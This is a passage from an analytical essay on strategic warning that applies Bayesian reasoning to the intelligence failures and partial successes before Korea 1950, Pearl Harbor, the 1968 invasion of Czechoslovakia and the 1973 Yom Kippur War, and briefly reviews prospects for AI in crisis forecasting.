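Independence matters just as much. The two indications are independent here if, whether or not an attack is coming, seeing one does not make the other more likely. A single order for a large exercise could both move the pontoons and clear the hospital beds. In the extreme case, where the second indication always accompanies the first, it adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent. Ticking off items on an indicator list does not account for this dependence.

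Bayes' rule also applies to indicators on the list that have no reports. Suppose that an army preparing to attack would call up reservists, that western collectors would have reported the call-up by now half the time, and that in peacetime they report one 5 percent of the time anyway. If they have reported nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 to 0.95, which lowers the estimate from 39 percent to about 25. If the collectors would have caught a real call-up only one time in ten, the lack of a report lowers the estimate only to about 37 percent.

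The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the ratios, so analysts have to estimate them from experience. In the late 1960s and 1970s, CIA analysts tried Bayesian estimates on live questions, including whether the Soviet Union would attack China after the border clashes of 1969. It did not, but that result favors a forecaster who had put the chance of an attack at 10 percent over one who had put it at 40 percent by only 0.90 to 0.60, or 3 to 2. It would take many such cases to find out whose estimates were better, and true warning crises are rare. The more certain benefit is that two analysts who disagree can find out whether they differ about the starting odds, the meaning of the pontoons or the competence of the collectors.

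### Computers

Grabo, who claimed no expertise in computers, doubted that they could make the judgment, because warning problems seldom repeat themselves, the data are incomplete, and nobody can tell whether some of the most important reports are true. She also pointed out that somebody must choose what to put into the machine, and that this person, probably not very senior, might influence the decision more than the policymaker. She suspected that a computer would be easier to deceive than a good analyst, because an enemy who plants false evidence tries to make the wrong conclusion look plausible and well supported.

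The worry about selection is sound, but it also applies to people. She herself says that analysts can select indications to support opposite opinions. A written calculation at least lets a colleague see what the analyst left out.

She did want computers to store facts about how the enemy would go to war, including the terms for each level of alert, soldiers' slang for their weapons, the wartime names of headquarters and the locations of reserve command posts. With such a store, the officials puzzling over "combat readiness number one" could have had their answer in minutes.

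Half a century later, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. Two of their reasons resemble Grabo's. Such events are rare and poorly recorded, and much depends on individual leaders who may act on impulse. Their finding describes the spring of 2025, and they expected the technology to change quickly. They thought the most promising uses were tracking risk indicators across more data and working out possible consequences immediately after a shock. For the nearer term, they recommended that analysts compare the outputs of several specialized models and treat each output as one more piece of evidence, not as a finished judgment.

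### Korea in 1950 and Ukraine in 2022

Grabo thought that the indications method had a "demonstrably good record." Her handbook opens with an anecdote from an interagency meeting, where someone remarked that analysts using the method had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

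The claim is too strong for the North Korean attack. By the spring of 1950 both of the early indications groups were gravely concerned that the Communist states were preparing aggression "in one or more areas," but Korea was only one of the places this warning might have meant. Nobody ordered extra collection against North Korea, such as flights to photograph its army. The day before the invasion, the US military attaché in Seoul reported considerable movement north of the border, possibly for maneuvers, but his message reached Washington some hours after the attack had begun. In 1987 Grabo herself wrote that the invasion caught the intelligence agencies "largely by surprise." A few analysts may have expected it, as "largely" implies, but the indications groups' general warning reached no policymaker and was at best a partial success.

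In the handbook she also argues that the probability of the attack had been very high and that people did not know it. That reasoning makes every surprise look like an error. But a probability depends on the available evidence, so an analyst who put the chance of an attack on South Korea at 20 percent that June might have reasoned well.

The evidence for a warning was stronger before the Chinese intervention. On 3 October 1950, China told the Indian ambassador that its forces would enter Korea if United Nations troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. American intelligence accepted that a substantial Chinese force was gathering in Manchuria, although most estimates put it at half its real size or less. Still, when Truman met General MacArthur, the UN commander, on 15 October, both thought intervention unlikely. UN troops first met Chinese units around the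 last week of October, and early in November Chinese propaganda shifted to all-out support for North Korea.

On 15 November the interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions issued what Grabo calls a substantial warning of major intervention, though not as clear a one as it might have been. The main Chinese offensive began twelve days later. By then Chinese soldiers had been fighting in Korea for a month, so the committee was forecasting how large the intervention would become. That still mattered most to the troops advancing toward the Chinese border, but nobody halted them or prepared defenses. Grabo could not establish who had read the judgment or believed it. The warning failed by her own rule that a warning must convince someone who can act.

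Policymakers may also believe a warning and still not do enough about it. Davis concludes from the public record that intelligence agencies gave strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack before September 2001, and that policymakers received and believed it. Protective measures to match the warning would have had political and economic drawbacks, and policymakers did not take them.

The American warning about Ukraine went much further. In the months before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the US government told its allies and then the public that an invasion was likely, and it published some of its intelligence. This was strategic warning because it left time to send weapons, prepare sanctions and move embassies. It did not stop the invasion, and several European governments doubted that Russia would do something so damaging to itself. The disagreement was mostly about Russia's intentions,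 since the troops were visible in commercial satellite photographs.

Balakrishnan and colleagues mention reports that an American company, Rhombus Power, also predicted the invasion with the help of AI. One reported success is weak evidence, because it does not show how often the system would have predicted invasions that never came.

American officials judged Russia's intentions correctly but expected its army to advance much faster than it did. Grabo had disputed the old military maxim that intelligence can measure an enemy's capabilities but not judge his intentions. She wrote that capabilities are sometimes harder to judge, because a count of units on a border leaves out supply, training, leadership and morale.

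## Pearl Harbor and Czechoslovakia: evidence not recognized and evidence not believed

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. This attack did more than any other surprise to make American officials want a warning service. Grabo thought it had discredited conventional ideas of how wars begin more than any other attack in the Second World War. It was especially disturbing because American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher, and senior officials in Washington expected war within days.

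*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (Wohlstetter, 1962) tries to explain why the attack surprised the United States. Much of the later writing on surprise attack builds on the book or disputes it. Wohlstetter borrows two terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading material around it. She argues that American officials had the relevant signals but could not pick them out of the noise. Different offices also held different signals. She gives Honolulu and Washington separate chapters because people in each place knew things that people in the other did not.

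Much of the noise was reasonable at the time. In October 1941 the Navy Department told its Pacific commander that war between Japan and the Soviet Union was a strong possibility. Washington had put Hawaii on full alert in June 1940, and no attack had come. Most of the evidence about Japan's next move concerned Southeast Asia. It was correct, since Japan attacked there too, but it was still noise to anyone trying to find out about Hawaii.

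### Four signals and their other meanings

On 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each, and which were tied up side by side. An Army station in Hawaii intercepted the message but had to send it to Washington, where the Army translated it on 9 October. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who followed Japan for Army intelligence, thought it unusual. Other officers thought the Japanese might be planning sabotage, working out how fast the fleet could put to sea, or just shortening their telegrams. Tokyo was also asking for ship reports from Manila and other ports. Nobody sent the message to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, or to General Walter Short, whose soldiers defended its base.

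Kimmel's own staff had the next signal. The Japanese navy changed its ships' radio call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, far sooner than usual. On 2 December the fleet intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told Kimmel he did not know where Japan's main carriers were. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu, without Layton knowing. But the carriers had also disappeared from radio traffic in February and July, and analysts believed they had been in home waters then, where they did not need long-range radio. Layton assumed they were there again.

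On 3 December the Navy Department told Kimmel that Tokyo had ordered several embassies and consulates, including those in Washington, London and Manila, to destroy most of their codes. Some naval officers in Washington took this to mean that war was certain. Kimmel thought Japan might be taking precautions in case the Americans and British seized its offices after it moved into Southeast Asia. He did not pass the message on to Short.

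The last signal arrived on the morning of the attack. Tokyo instructed its ambassador to deliver a final note to the US government at exactly 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. That was also the middle of the night in Malaya and the Philippines, a plausible time for a landing. Bratton saw the instruction at about nine and tried to reach General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, who was out riding. Marshall later sent a warning to Hawaii, the Philippines, Panama and California, in which he wrote, "Just what significance the hour set may have we do not know." The Army's radio link to Hawaii was not working, so the Army sent the warning there by commercial telegram, and it reached Short after the attack.

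Secrecy made it harder to connect these items. Only a handful of people in Washington could read the decrypted diplomatic messages. A courier usually brought them in a locked pouch, waited, and took them away, so a reader in December had no copy of the October harbor message and would have had to remember it. Nobody was keeping anything like Grabo's indications chronology, which could have listed the harbor message, the change of call signs and the missing carriers within a few lines of each other.

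### How much of the evidence pointed to Hawaii?

Wohlstetter wrote that all the Americans lacked was the date, a precise list of targets, and the ability to estimate "Japanese desperation and daring," but these were large gaps. The historian David Kahn argued in 1991 that no intercept had ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so analysts could not have found the plan in their material however well they sorted it. Japan's navy had not told its diplomats about the plan, and American codebreakers could read very little of the code that carried the fleet's operational messages. On this view, the failure was one of collection. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) similarly argues, from a wider set of cases, that general warnings are usually available before an attack but seldom prevent it, and that success depends on specific intelligence and on leaders willing to listen to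 it.

The likelihood ratio helps show how much of this objection is right. Tokyo was much more likely to order its embassies to burn their codes if it was about to fight the United States than if it was not, so the order was strong evidence of war. But the order was about equally likely whether Japan planned to strike Manila or Hawaii first, so the ratio between those two targets is close to 1 and the order hardly helps to distinguish them. The same applies to most of the evidence officials had.

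The American military expected war before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November, the Navy sent Kimmel a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula, and Borneo as possible targets. The Army sent Short a similar message the same day. He replied that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and he had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. Washington did not correct him. The Navy's warning correctly predicted war but did not identify Pearl Harbor as a target.

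A few items did favor Hawaii. If an analyst had put the chance of a raid there at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and judged the harbor message three times as likely if Japan was planning one, the odds would have risen to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If he had also judged the carriers twice as likely to be missing before a raid, the odds would have risen to 6 to 19, or about 24 percent. These numbers are invented, but they seem generous. Even with all the evidence in one file, a good analyst would probably still have thought an attack on Hawaii less likely than not.

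He might also have thought it likely enough to justify searching the sea to the north. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses Pearl Harbor as its example, models the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more. The choice depends on the probability of attack and the harm each mistake would do. An alert in Hawaii would have used up fuel and patrol aircraft and interrupted training, but being caught unprepared could mean losing the fleet, so a probability well below one half can justify an alert. Kahn's objection does not refute this part of Wohlstetter's argument. Combining the signals would have given Kimmel and Short better reasons to prepare for an attack that nobody could rule out, even though it would not have revealed the plan.

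Her argument about unrecognized evidence is strongest for the final hour. Just after seven that morning, more than fifty minutes before the bombs fell, an Army radar crew in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer they telephoned was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. This evidence did point to Hawaii, but he didn't connect it with an attack because the possibility of one hadn't occurred to him.

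In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations" more than any lack of skill in reading signals. In another passage of the foreword, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling lists among the sources of surprise the contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of." Short believed the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while naval officers believed the Army had its radar and guns on full alert.

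Six months later, many of the same intelligence officers could read parts of the Japanese naval code, and they told Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, that Japan would attack Midway Island in early June. He believed them and had his carriers waiting. Dahl contrasts Midway with Pearl Harbor. Midway also supports Kahn, because the Navy had collected evidence that identified the target, even though the noise remained.

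### Czechoslovakia from January to July 1968

The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 presented nearly the opposite problem. Western governments knew for months that the Soviet Union threatened the country, and they had a fair idea of how many divisions stood on Czechoslovakia's borders. But they did not know whether the Soviet leaders would order those divisions to cross.

Alexander Dubček became head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968 and began relaxing censorship and reforming the party and the economy. He kept promising that the country would stay in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Soviet leaders feared the reforms would spread, and at a meeting in Dresden on 23 March they told him to be careful. According to the CIA's *Czechoslovakia* (1970), a secret study of how Moscow lost control of the country and regained it, the Soviets had probably been considering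 stronger military pressure since about then. By the end of April they had worked out ways to get troops into the country without an outright invasion.

Soviet units in Poland and East Germany began the first large movement toward the Czechoslovak border on about 7–8 May. According to a CIA retrospective essay (2009), the agency reported on 9 May that troops had been seen south of Kraków, and it counted 39 Soviet divisions available for an intervention. It concluded that Moscow was making a show of force to pressure the Czechoslovaks to slow their reforms. In a cable the next day, the agency expressed hope that the Soviets would take no military measures.

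In June, Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia for a command exercise called Šumava. The exercise ended on 30 June, but many of the Soviet troops stayed, and by 12 July the Czechoslovak government was negotiating for their departure. The CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, a collection of declassified documents, includes a memorandum of that date stating that the Soviets had "in a real sense" already intervened militarily. Another July memorandum in the collection judged that Moscow would probably stop short of military intervention, but no longer ruled it out.

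Relations worsened in mid-July. *From Spring Part One*, the first part of a history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, describes a press conference at which General Václav Prchlík criticized Soviet dominance of the alliance. Moscow was also getting reports that officers under his guidance were planning to resist an invasion. On 17 July the CIA's Office of National Estimates told the agency's director, Richard Helms, that it knew of "no way of foretelling the precise event" that might set off an extreme Soviet reaction.

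On 23 July the Soviet Union announced a rear-services exercise called Niemen, officially to practice supplying and maintaining the army. The army recalled reservists, took trucks from the civilian economy and mobilized units from Latvia to Ukraine. *Intelligence, warning, and policy* (Brand, 2020) cites a memorandum of 25 July in which Art McCafferty of the White House staff told Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, that he and the intelligence people leaned toward thinking it was an exercise. The next day the CIA reported that the Polish government was under great pressure to prepare for an invasion and that five Polish divisions were at high readiness. Most of the Soviet troops in Czechoslovakia left at about this time, but stopped just outside the country and did not take down their route signs.

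On 2 August the CIA's Office of Strategic Research reported that five field armies stood near the border and that the number of tactical aircraft nearby had risen by 70 percent. The Soviet command appeared to have made enough preparations in about two weeks to intervene if the political leaders thought it necessary.

### August

The political signs then changed. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders had just finished four days of talks at Čierna nad Tisou, on their common border. On 3 August the Warsaw Pact leaders met Dubček in Bratislava and signed a declaration of solidarity. The Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia. Between 7 and 9 August most members of the Politburo, the group that ruled the Soviet Union, left Moscow for summer holidays. On 9 August the CIA's weekly summary carried an article headed "Czechoslovakia Wins Respite From the USSR."

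The troops did not go home. On 10 August the Warsaw Pact announced a communications exercise, and an air defense exercise ran from 11 to 20 August. But American analysts could no longer see the forces well. Reconnaissance satellites of the time dropped their film to earth in canisters, and the Air Force did not recover the canister from the satellite in orbit until after the invasion. The film showed airfields packed with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones.

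Around 18 August, Soviet military radio in Central Europe went silent. The CIA essay treats the silence as a clear signal that the Soviets had decided to invade. In hindsight it was, but the Japanese carriers had also gone silent at various times in 1941 without then attacking. An internal draft review from November 1968, reprinted in the CIA collection, however, acknowledges that intelligence had been unable to report when the Soviets were deciding, when the troops received their orders, or when they began to move.

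On 20 August, Helms learned from a wire-service report that the Soviet leaders had returned to Moscow for an urgent Politburo meeting. Only a crisis would normally bring them back in August. With the armies still on alert, he and two senior colleagues concluded that an invasion was probably coming, and he told President Johnson in person. "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us," Johnson replied. Helms did not know that the Soviet premier had proposed the day before that Johnson announce on 21 August that the two countries would hold talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

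Johnson's explanation was wrong but plausible, since a single meeting might have dealt with either subject and only he knew about both. At 11 that night, Prague time, Soviet special forces landed at the city's airport. About 20 divisions followed, some 250,000 men in all.

### Pressure, invasion and the date

The Soviet leaders needed much the same preparations whether they meant to invade or only to frighten Dubček into backing down. Even a threat required armies on the border, supplies behind them and practice at moving together, because it had to be credible. Each failed threat also gave Moscow a reason to make the next one larger. The CIA study of 1970 lists a credible willingness to intervene among the conditions for Soviet control over allied countries, and adds that people in both Communist and non-Communist countries had gradually stopped believing in that willingness.

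An additional division on the border therefore helped less in telling pressure from invasion than the size of the force might suggest. The memorandum of 2 August accordingly considered more than troop numbers. It noted that the units that moved in May and June were at peacetime strength and lacked the support needed for extended fighting, so those movements had been mainly a show of force. Soviet divisions could fight for only a few days without supply organizations that, outside East Germany, hardly existed in peacetime. From mid-July the army was creating them by calling up reservists and vehicles, a step that had no peacetime precedent and risked a Western reaction. Patton had wanted warning analysts to distinguish this kind of preparation from gestures that took little effort or risk. The call-up didn't settle the question, because a government whose first bluff had failed might go to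 greater lengths to make a second one convincing, but it should have raised the estimated likelihood of invasion more than anything seen in May.

It also qualifies the common claim that the invading units had been ready for three months. Some had been near the border since early May, and the defector's regiment received its ammunition that month, but the force as a whole could not have sustained a campaign until about the end of July.

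Either way, readiness was a poor guide to the date. Almost fifteen weeks passed between 8 May and the invasion on 20 August. An analyst who warned every Monday that the invasion would come within seven days would have been wrong fourteen times before he was right, and few people would have kept listening. The Soviet leaders seem to have made their final decision only on 17 or 18 August, so if he had instead waited for a sign that the date was fixed, he would have had at most three days to find one.

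He could still have given strategic warning, which does not require a date. In early August he could have written that the Soviet Union would probably invade unless Dubček gave way, and that no exercise or friendly communiqué should count as reassurance until the reservists went home.

### Who had been warned?

Grabo, who was working at the National Indications Center during the crisis, thought there had been plenty of indications but people had not believed them. Some of the disbelief was inside the intelligence agencies. Even the CIA essay, which defends the agency's record, says most analysts expected the Soviet Union to show restraint.

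The essay's defense is that "ample, precise, and accurate strategic warning" had reached Washington all summer and that nobody withdrew it. Helms argued similarly at a meeting on 22 August, the day after the invasion, citing the 2 August memorandum as evidence that intelligence had basically done its job. Brand disagrees, concluding that the agencies' warnings were neither forceful enough to overcome the belief that Moscow would hold back nor convincing enough to change existing policy.

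Brand has the stronger argument, at least if a warning has to convince its recipient. The memorandum of 2 August was an excellent account of what the Soviet army could do. But its main sentence left the decision to the Soviet political leaders without estimating what they would decide, and Grabo thought a busy reader would find exactly this wording reassuring. Later readers have also read too much into the memorandum. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* reports that the agency said an invasion could happen two weeks later, but the two weeks in the memorandum are the time the Soviets had already spent preparing.

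NSA's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, which continues the agency's history, states that Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and David McManis, the deputy chief of the White House Situation Room, were convinced that an invasion was imminent but could not predict its date. If so, Johnson dismissed the idea when Helms raised it even though his own adviser expected an invasion. The history also repeats a scholar's suggestion that the Defense Intelligence Agency would almost certainly have issued a warning by 19 August if it had already had the system it later developed. That may be right, since Soviet forces were more ready than at any earlier point in the crisis. A formal report on 19 August would probably have given Johnson one more day, and he would still have had to weigh it against the letter about arms talks.

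The same history asks whether this was an intelligence failure and answers "yes and no." It quotes Angelo Codevilla, who thought that intercepted conversations were relevant but so numerous that they confused even the most experienced analysts. The distinction between the two cases is therefore not perfectly clean, because some evidence in 1968 was also hard to recognize in the mass of reports, although much of that mass was about the right country and the right army.

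The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) describes two conditions that can contribute to surprise, and both were present before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. An attacker may disguise preparations as exercises, as Russia did before invading Ukraine in 2022, or observers may assume that an event cannot happen and dismiss the signs of it. Its example of the second is the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, which began less than seven months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. American analysts saw the Communist buildup but did not expect what followed.

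Warning might not have saved Czechoslovakia, because the United States was not going to fight the Soviet Union over it. But a warning could have kept Johnson from planning a joint announcement with Moscow for the day Soviet tanks were in Prague.

Better intelligence would probably have helped at Pearl Harbor. If American codebreakers had been able to read the Japanese naval code in November 1941, or if patrol aircraft had found the carriers, Kimmel would have had evidence about Hawaii itself, as Nimitz later had about Midway. In August 1968, film of the white crosses might have persuaded some doubters if it had arrived in time, since vehicles meant only to frighten the Czechoslovaks from across the border would not need markings. But another photograph of the same divisions would not have persuaded someone who already accepted that they were there and thought the Soviet leaders would not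 use them. Better collection can help people who lack the evidence or cannot recognize it, but it does much less for people who have the evidence and do not believe what it implies.

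## Yom Kippur 1973 and the dispute over whether surprise is inevitable

In the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence had detailed evidence that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war, but it also had an argument that they would not start one. Both countries attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish year. They wanted to recover territory Israel had captured in 1967. Israel won after 19 days of fighting, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

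Israel depended on warning more than most countries because it kept a small regular army and relied on reservists, who needed a day or more to reach their units and collect their equipment. The director of military intelligence, Eli Ze'ira, had assured the army that he could warn of an all-out war in time for an orderly call-up, and the army based its defense plans on that assurance.

### The conception

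Israelis later called the argument against war "the conception." The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, described it as two premises:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, particularly at the main airfields, and so paralyze the Israeli air force.
2. Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

Egypt did not have the aircraft, so by the first premise it would not attack. By the second, neither would Syria.

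A delivery of long-range bombers or a report that Egypt's leaders had changed their minds could have upset this argument, but no number of tanks beside the Suez Canal could, because the argument did not involve troops. It had been a good argument, since it came from reliable secret reports about what Egypt's leaders thought they needed and had fitted events for several years. During 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat decided on a smaller war that did not require bombers. His army would cross the canal, seize a strip of the Sinai Peninsula under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles, and hold it while outside powers pressed for a settlement. Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Ze'ira denied it. Either way, military intelligence kept relying on the old premise.

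American analysts had a similar argument. *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (Shryock, 1977) describes it as a faulty syllogism: an Arab attack could end only in disastrous defeat, any rational man could see this, the Arab leaders were rational, and so they would not attack. Sadat was rational, but he expected to gain politically from a war he might lose militarily. Some Americans had understood this, and judged in a National Intelligence Estimate of May 1973 that if Egypt attacked it would do so "in spite of the military consequences" (quoted in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Penney, 2012). That spring the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that in certain circumstances the Arabs would probably attack in the fall, mainly for political ends. Those circumstances came about over the summer. By October the analysts seem to have forgotten the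 idea, and the officials who later investigated could not satisfactorily explain why.

An analyst who is certain of a premise cannot learn from evidence against it. Suppose a less certain analyst allows a 10 percent chance that the conception is out of date. He puts the chance of an attack in the coming days at 20 percent if it is and zero if it isn't, which makes 2 percent overall, or odds of 2 to 98. He then receives indications that he judges thirty times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't. The odds become 60 to 98, a probability of about 38 percent. A colleague who is certain of the conception starts at zero and stays there, because thirty times zero is zero. In this invented example, a slight doubt about the conception is enough for the first analyst to become seriously worried, without rejecting it.

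### The spring alert and the autumn indications

Egypt had already moved forces toward the canal in the spring of 1973, while Sadat threatened war. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness at considerable expense. Ze'ira thought war unlikely, and no war came. According to Penney, American officials believed that negotiations had averted an attack. Sadat had threatened war repeatedly in the previous two years, and had announced that 1971 would be the "year of decision," but that year passed without a war.

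It is hard to say whether the spring alert was a false alarm, because Sadat may have been bluffing or may have intended to attack and then postponed it. The effect on the autumn was the same either way, because Ze'ira had been right when more cautious men had been wrong. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* notes that the new Egyptian build-up resembled the one in May.

The Syrian army began gathering near the Golan Heights in September. On the 25th, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv, although his country was officially at war with Israel, and warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrians were in position to attack. Israeli military intelligence reasoned that Syria might instead fear a larger Israeli attack, because Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September. In early October,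 a Syrian officer also told the CIA that the build-up was defensive.

Other reports reaching the CIA contradicted him. Penney describes a mid-September report that senior Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation and would move their forces under the guise of training. Another, dated 29 September, described a planned Syrian assault by at least four divisions on an 80-kilometer front. Brigade commanders already had their orders and were briefing their battalion commanders in secret.

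Egypt announced a large exercise for early October. It had held similar exercises before, so Israeli analysts had a ready explanation for the troops, the bridging equipment and the radio traffic. The Agranat Commission found that the deployment along the two fronts was unprecedented in size and orientation. Some details also fitted an exercise badly. For example, the Egyptian army had given its soldiers permission to break the Ramadan fast.

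On the night of 4–5 October, Israeli intelligence learned that the Soviet Union was hurriedly evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. This was the hardest indication to explain. The Soviets might have heard from their allies that Israel was about to attack, or they might have quarreled with them, as in 1972, when Sadat expelled most of his Soviet military advisers. Ze'ira later testified that the evacuation troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. The commission dates the first loss of confidence in his organization to that Friday morning, but the organization still assessed war as "low probability" and even "lower than low."

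Each innocent explanation was reasonable on its own, but together they required an Egyptian exercise, a Syrian fear of Israel and a Soviet scare or quarrel to occur in the same few days for largely separate reasons. A joint attack would have explained all three countries' activity. The second premise, that Syria would not fight alone, obscured the coincidence because analysts who had already explained Egypt's army as an exercise could use it to dismiss Syria's.

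### Deception and secrecy

The Egyptian deception worked largely because nearly everyone taking part in the exercise believed it was real. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, which draws on the commission's records, reports that on 4 October, two days before the attack, over 93% of officers were still unaware of it. An Israeli spy who befriended an Egyptian colonel that week would probably have been told, sincerely, that the army was on maneuvers, and intercepted conversations between such officers would have confirmed it.

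Israel had two sources that might have overcome this. One was a set of battery-powered listening devices hidden inside Egypt, which Israelis still call only the "special means." In 1972 the commander of signals intelligence had assured Meir that they would reveal an attack. Ze'ira told the commission that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. He would keep the conception until the devices showed unambiguously that it had failed.

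Ze'ira's organization switched the listening devices on for only a few hours, several days before the war, and heard nothing unusual. Former officers and historians say that Ze'ira refused to use them earlier because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to risk losing them, though he denied this. If they are right, the decision to use the devices depended on the judgment the devices were supposed to check. Israel's leaders apparently took the lack of alarming intercepts as reassurance. But a switched-off device is silent whether or not an attack is coming, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

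The other source was Ashraf Marwan, a Mossad spy and a son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser. About a day and a half before the war he sent word that it was imminent, and Zamir flew to London to meet him on the night of 5 October. At about 4:30 the next morning, Ze'ira told the army that Egypt and Syria would attack on both fronts at six that evening. They attacked at two in the afternoon. Ze'ira later argued that Marwan was a double agent who had deliberately warned Israel too late. Other Israeli intelligence officers have defended Marwan as a genuine and exceptional source.

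Not everyone in military intelligence accepted the conception. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs thought war was certain or highly likely. That day the research division issued a long document listing the Egyptian and Syrian preparations in such detail that an experienced reader might well have concluded that war was about to begin. But paragraph 40 stated that, to the best of the division's estimate, Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed, so the probability of war was low. The document's recipients knew about this estimate but not about the five analysts' views.

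### What the Agranat Commission found

Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, led the inquiry. IDF Archives' *Agranat Committee* lists the other members as a second judge, the state comptroller and two retired generals. Their final report, of January 1975, ran to more than 1,500 pages. The interim report of April 1974 gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: analysts had stubbornly adhered to a conception that had become obsolete, Ze'ira had promised a warning that nobody could guarantee, and analysts had explained away numerous reports that contradicted the conception. The report also blamed Ze'ira for being too cautious to use additional measures that might have produced more information.

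The commission found that, on the information he had, Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up of reserves at the beginning of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, "even assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear." As at Pearl Harbor, an attack did not have to be likely to justify an alert. The commission also found that the army had no properly detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular forces alone. The planners had not prepared one because they relied on receiving a warning.

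INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* is more favorable to Elazar. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Ze'ira considered war extremely unlikely. The next morning he proposed striking first from the air, but Meir and the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, refused because of the diplomatic risk. INSS credits him with a clear approach to managing risk but agrees that his measures were far from sufficient. Both he and Dayan misjudged how hard it would be for the regular army to contain the attack until the reserves arrived.

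According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, the commission recommended dismissing four intelligence officers: Ze'ira, his deputy for research, the head of the Egyptian desk, and the chief intelligence officer of Southern Command, which faced Egypt. It also recommended ending Elazar's appointment. It did not find Dayan at fault, reasoning that a reasonable minister was not obliged to go beyond what his military advisers proposed, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilization on Saturday morning. Many Israelis were outraged that the officers took the blame, and Meir resigned within two weeks.

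The commission had identified a structural problem that the dismissals could not fix. Military intelligence was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence for the government, so ministers heard only one opinion. The commission recommended building up research in the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry, and giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser.

Dissent within military intelligence was difficult before the war. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning, shortly before the war, that Syria would attack. In Southern Command, a lieutenant named Binyamin Siman-Tov wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior, who accepted the conception, did not forward the papers to headquarters.

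### What the Americans found

The American post-mortem appeared in December 1973. Its staff had read everything the intelligence agencies published on the subject from May to early October, reviewed thousands of reports and interviewed scores of people. Shryock, who was largely responsible for the post-mortem program, wrote his account of it from memory and press reports, but the main conclusions are on record elsewhere. The evidence had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate," and the judgment drawn from it had been "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong. The staff found no official statement by an analytical office that amounted to a warning.

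Penney, a CIA historian, disputes the common belief that analysts ignored the evidence. They received the reports, debated them and wrote about them, then concluded there would be no war. This account is probably fairer to the analysts, but it makes the failure more disturbing, because they openly discussed the right hypothesis and still rejected it.

The formal warning system also failed. On 4 October the interagency Watch Committee reported that major hostilities remained "unlikely for the immediate future." The Middle East was not the committee's main business, but it had been created to collect indications, had a great many of them, and still reached the wrong conclusion. This failure weakens Grabo's claim that the method has a good record.

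The National Security Agency says it knew the attack was coming. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, argues from declassified histories that the agency had concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October. Its specialists had noticed unusual military movements and changes in how the Egyptians protected their communications. The agency was sending out about 200 reports a week on the preparations, too many for most analysts to read. Its charter restricted it to reporting what it intercepted, so it could not easily state its own conclusion. It eventually took the unusual step of sending a briefer to the CIA. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* dates the briefing to 4 October and describes the briefer as an intern. The CIA analysts were skeptical and thought the movements looked like another exercise.

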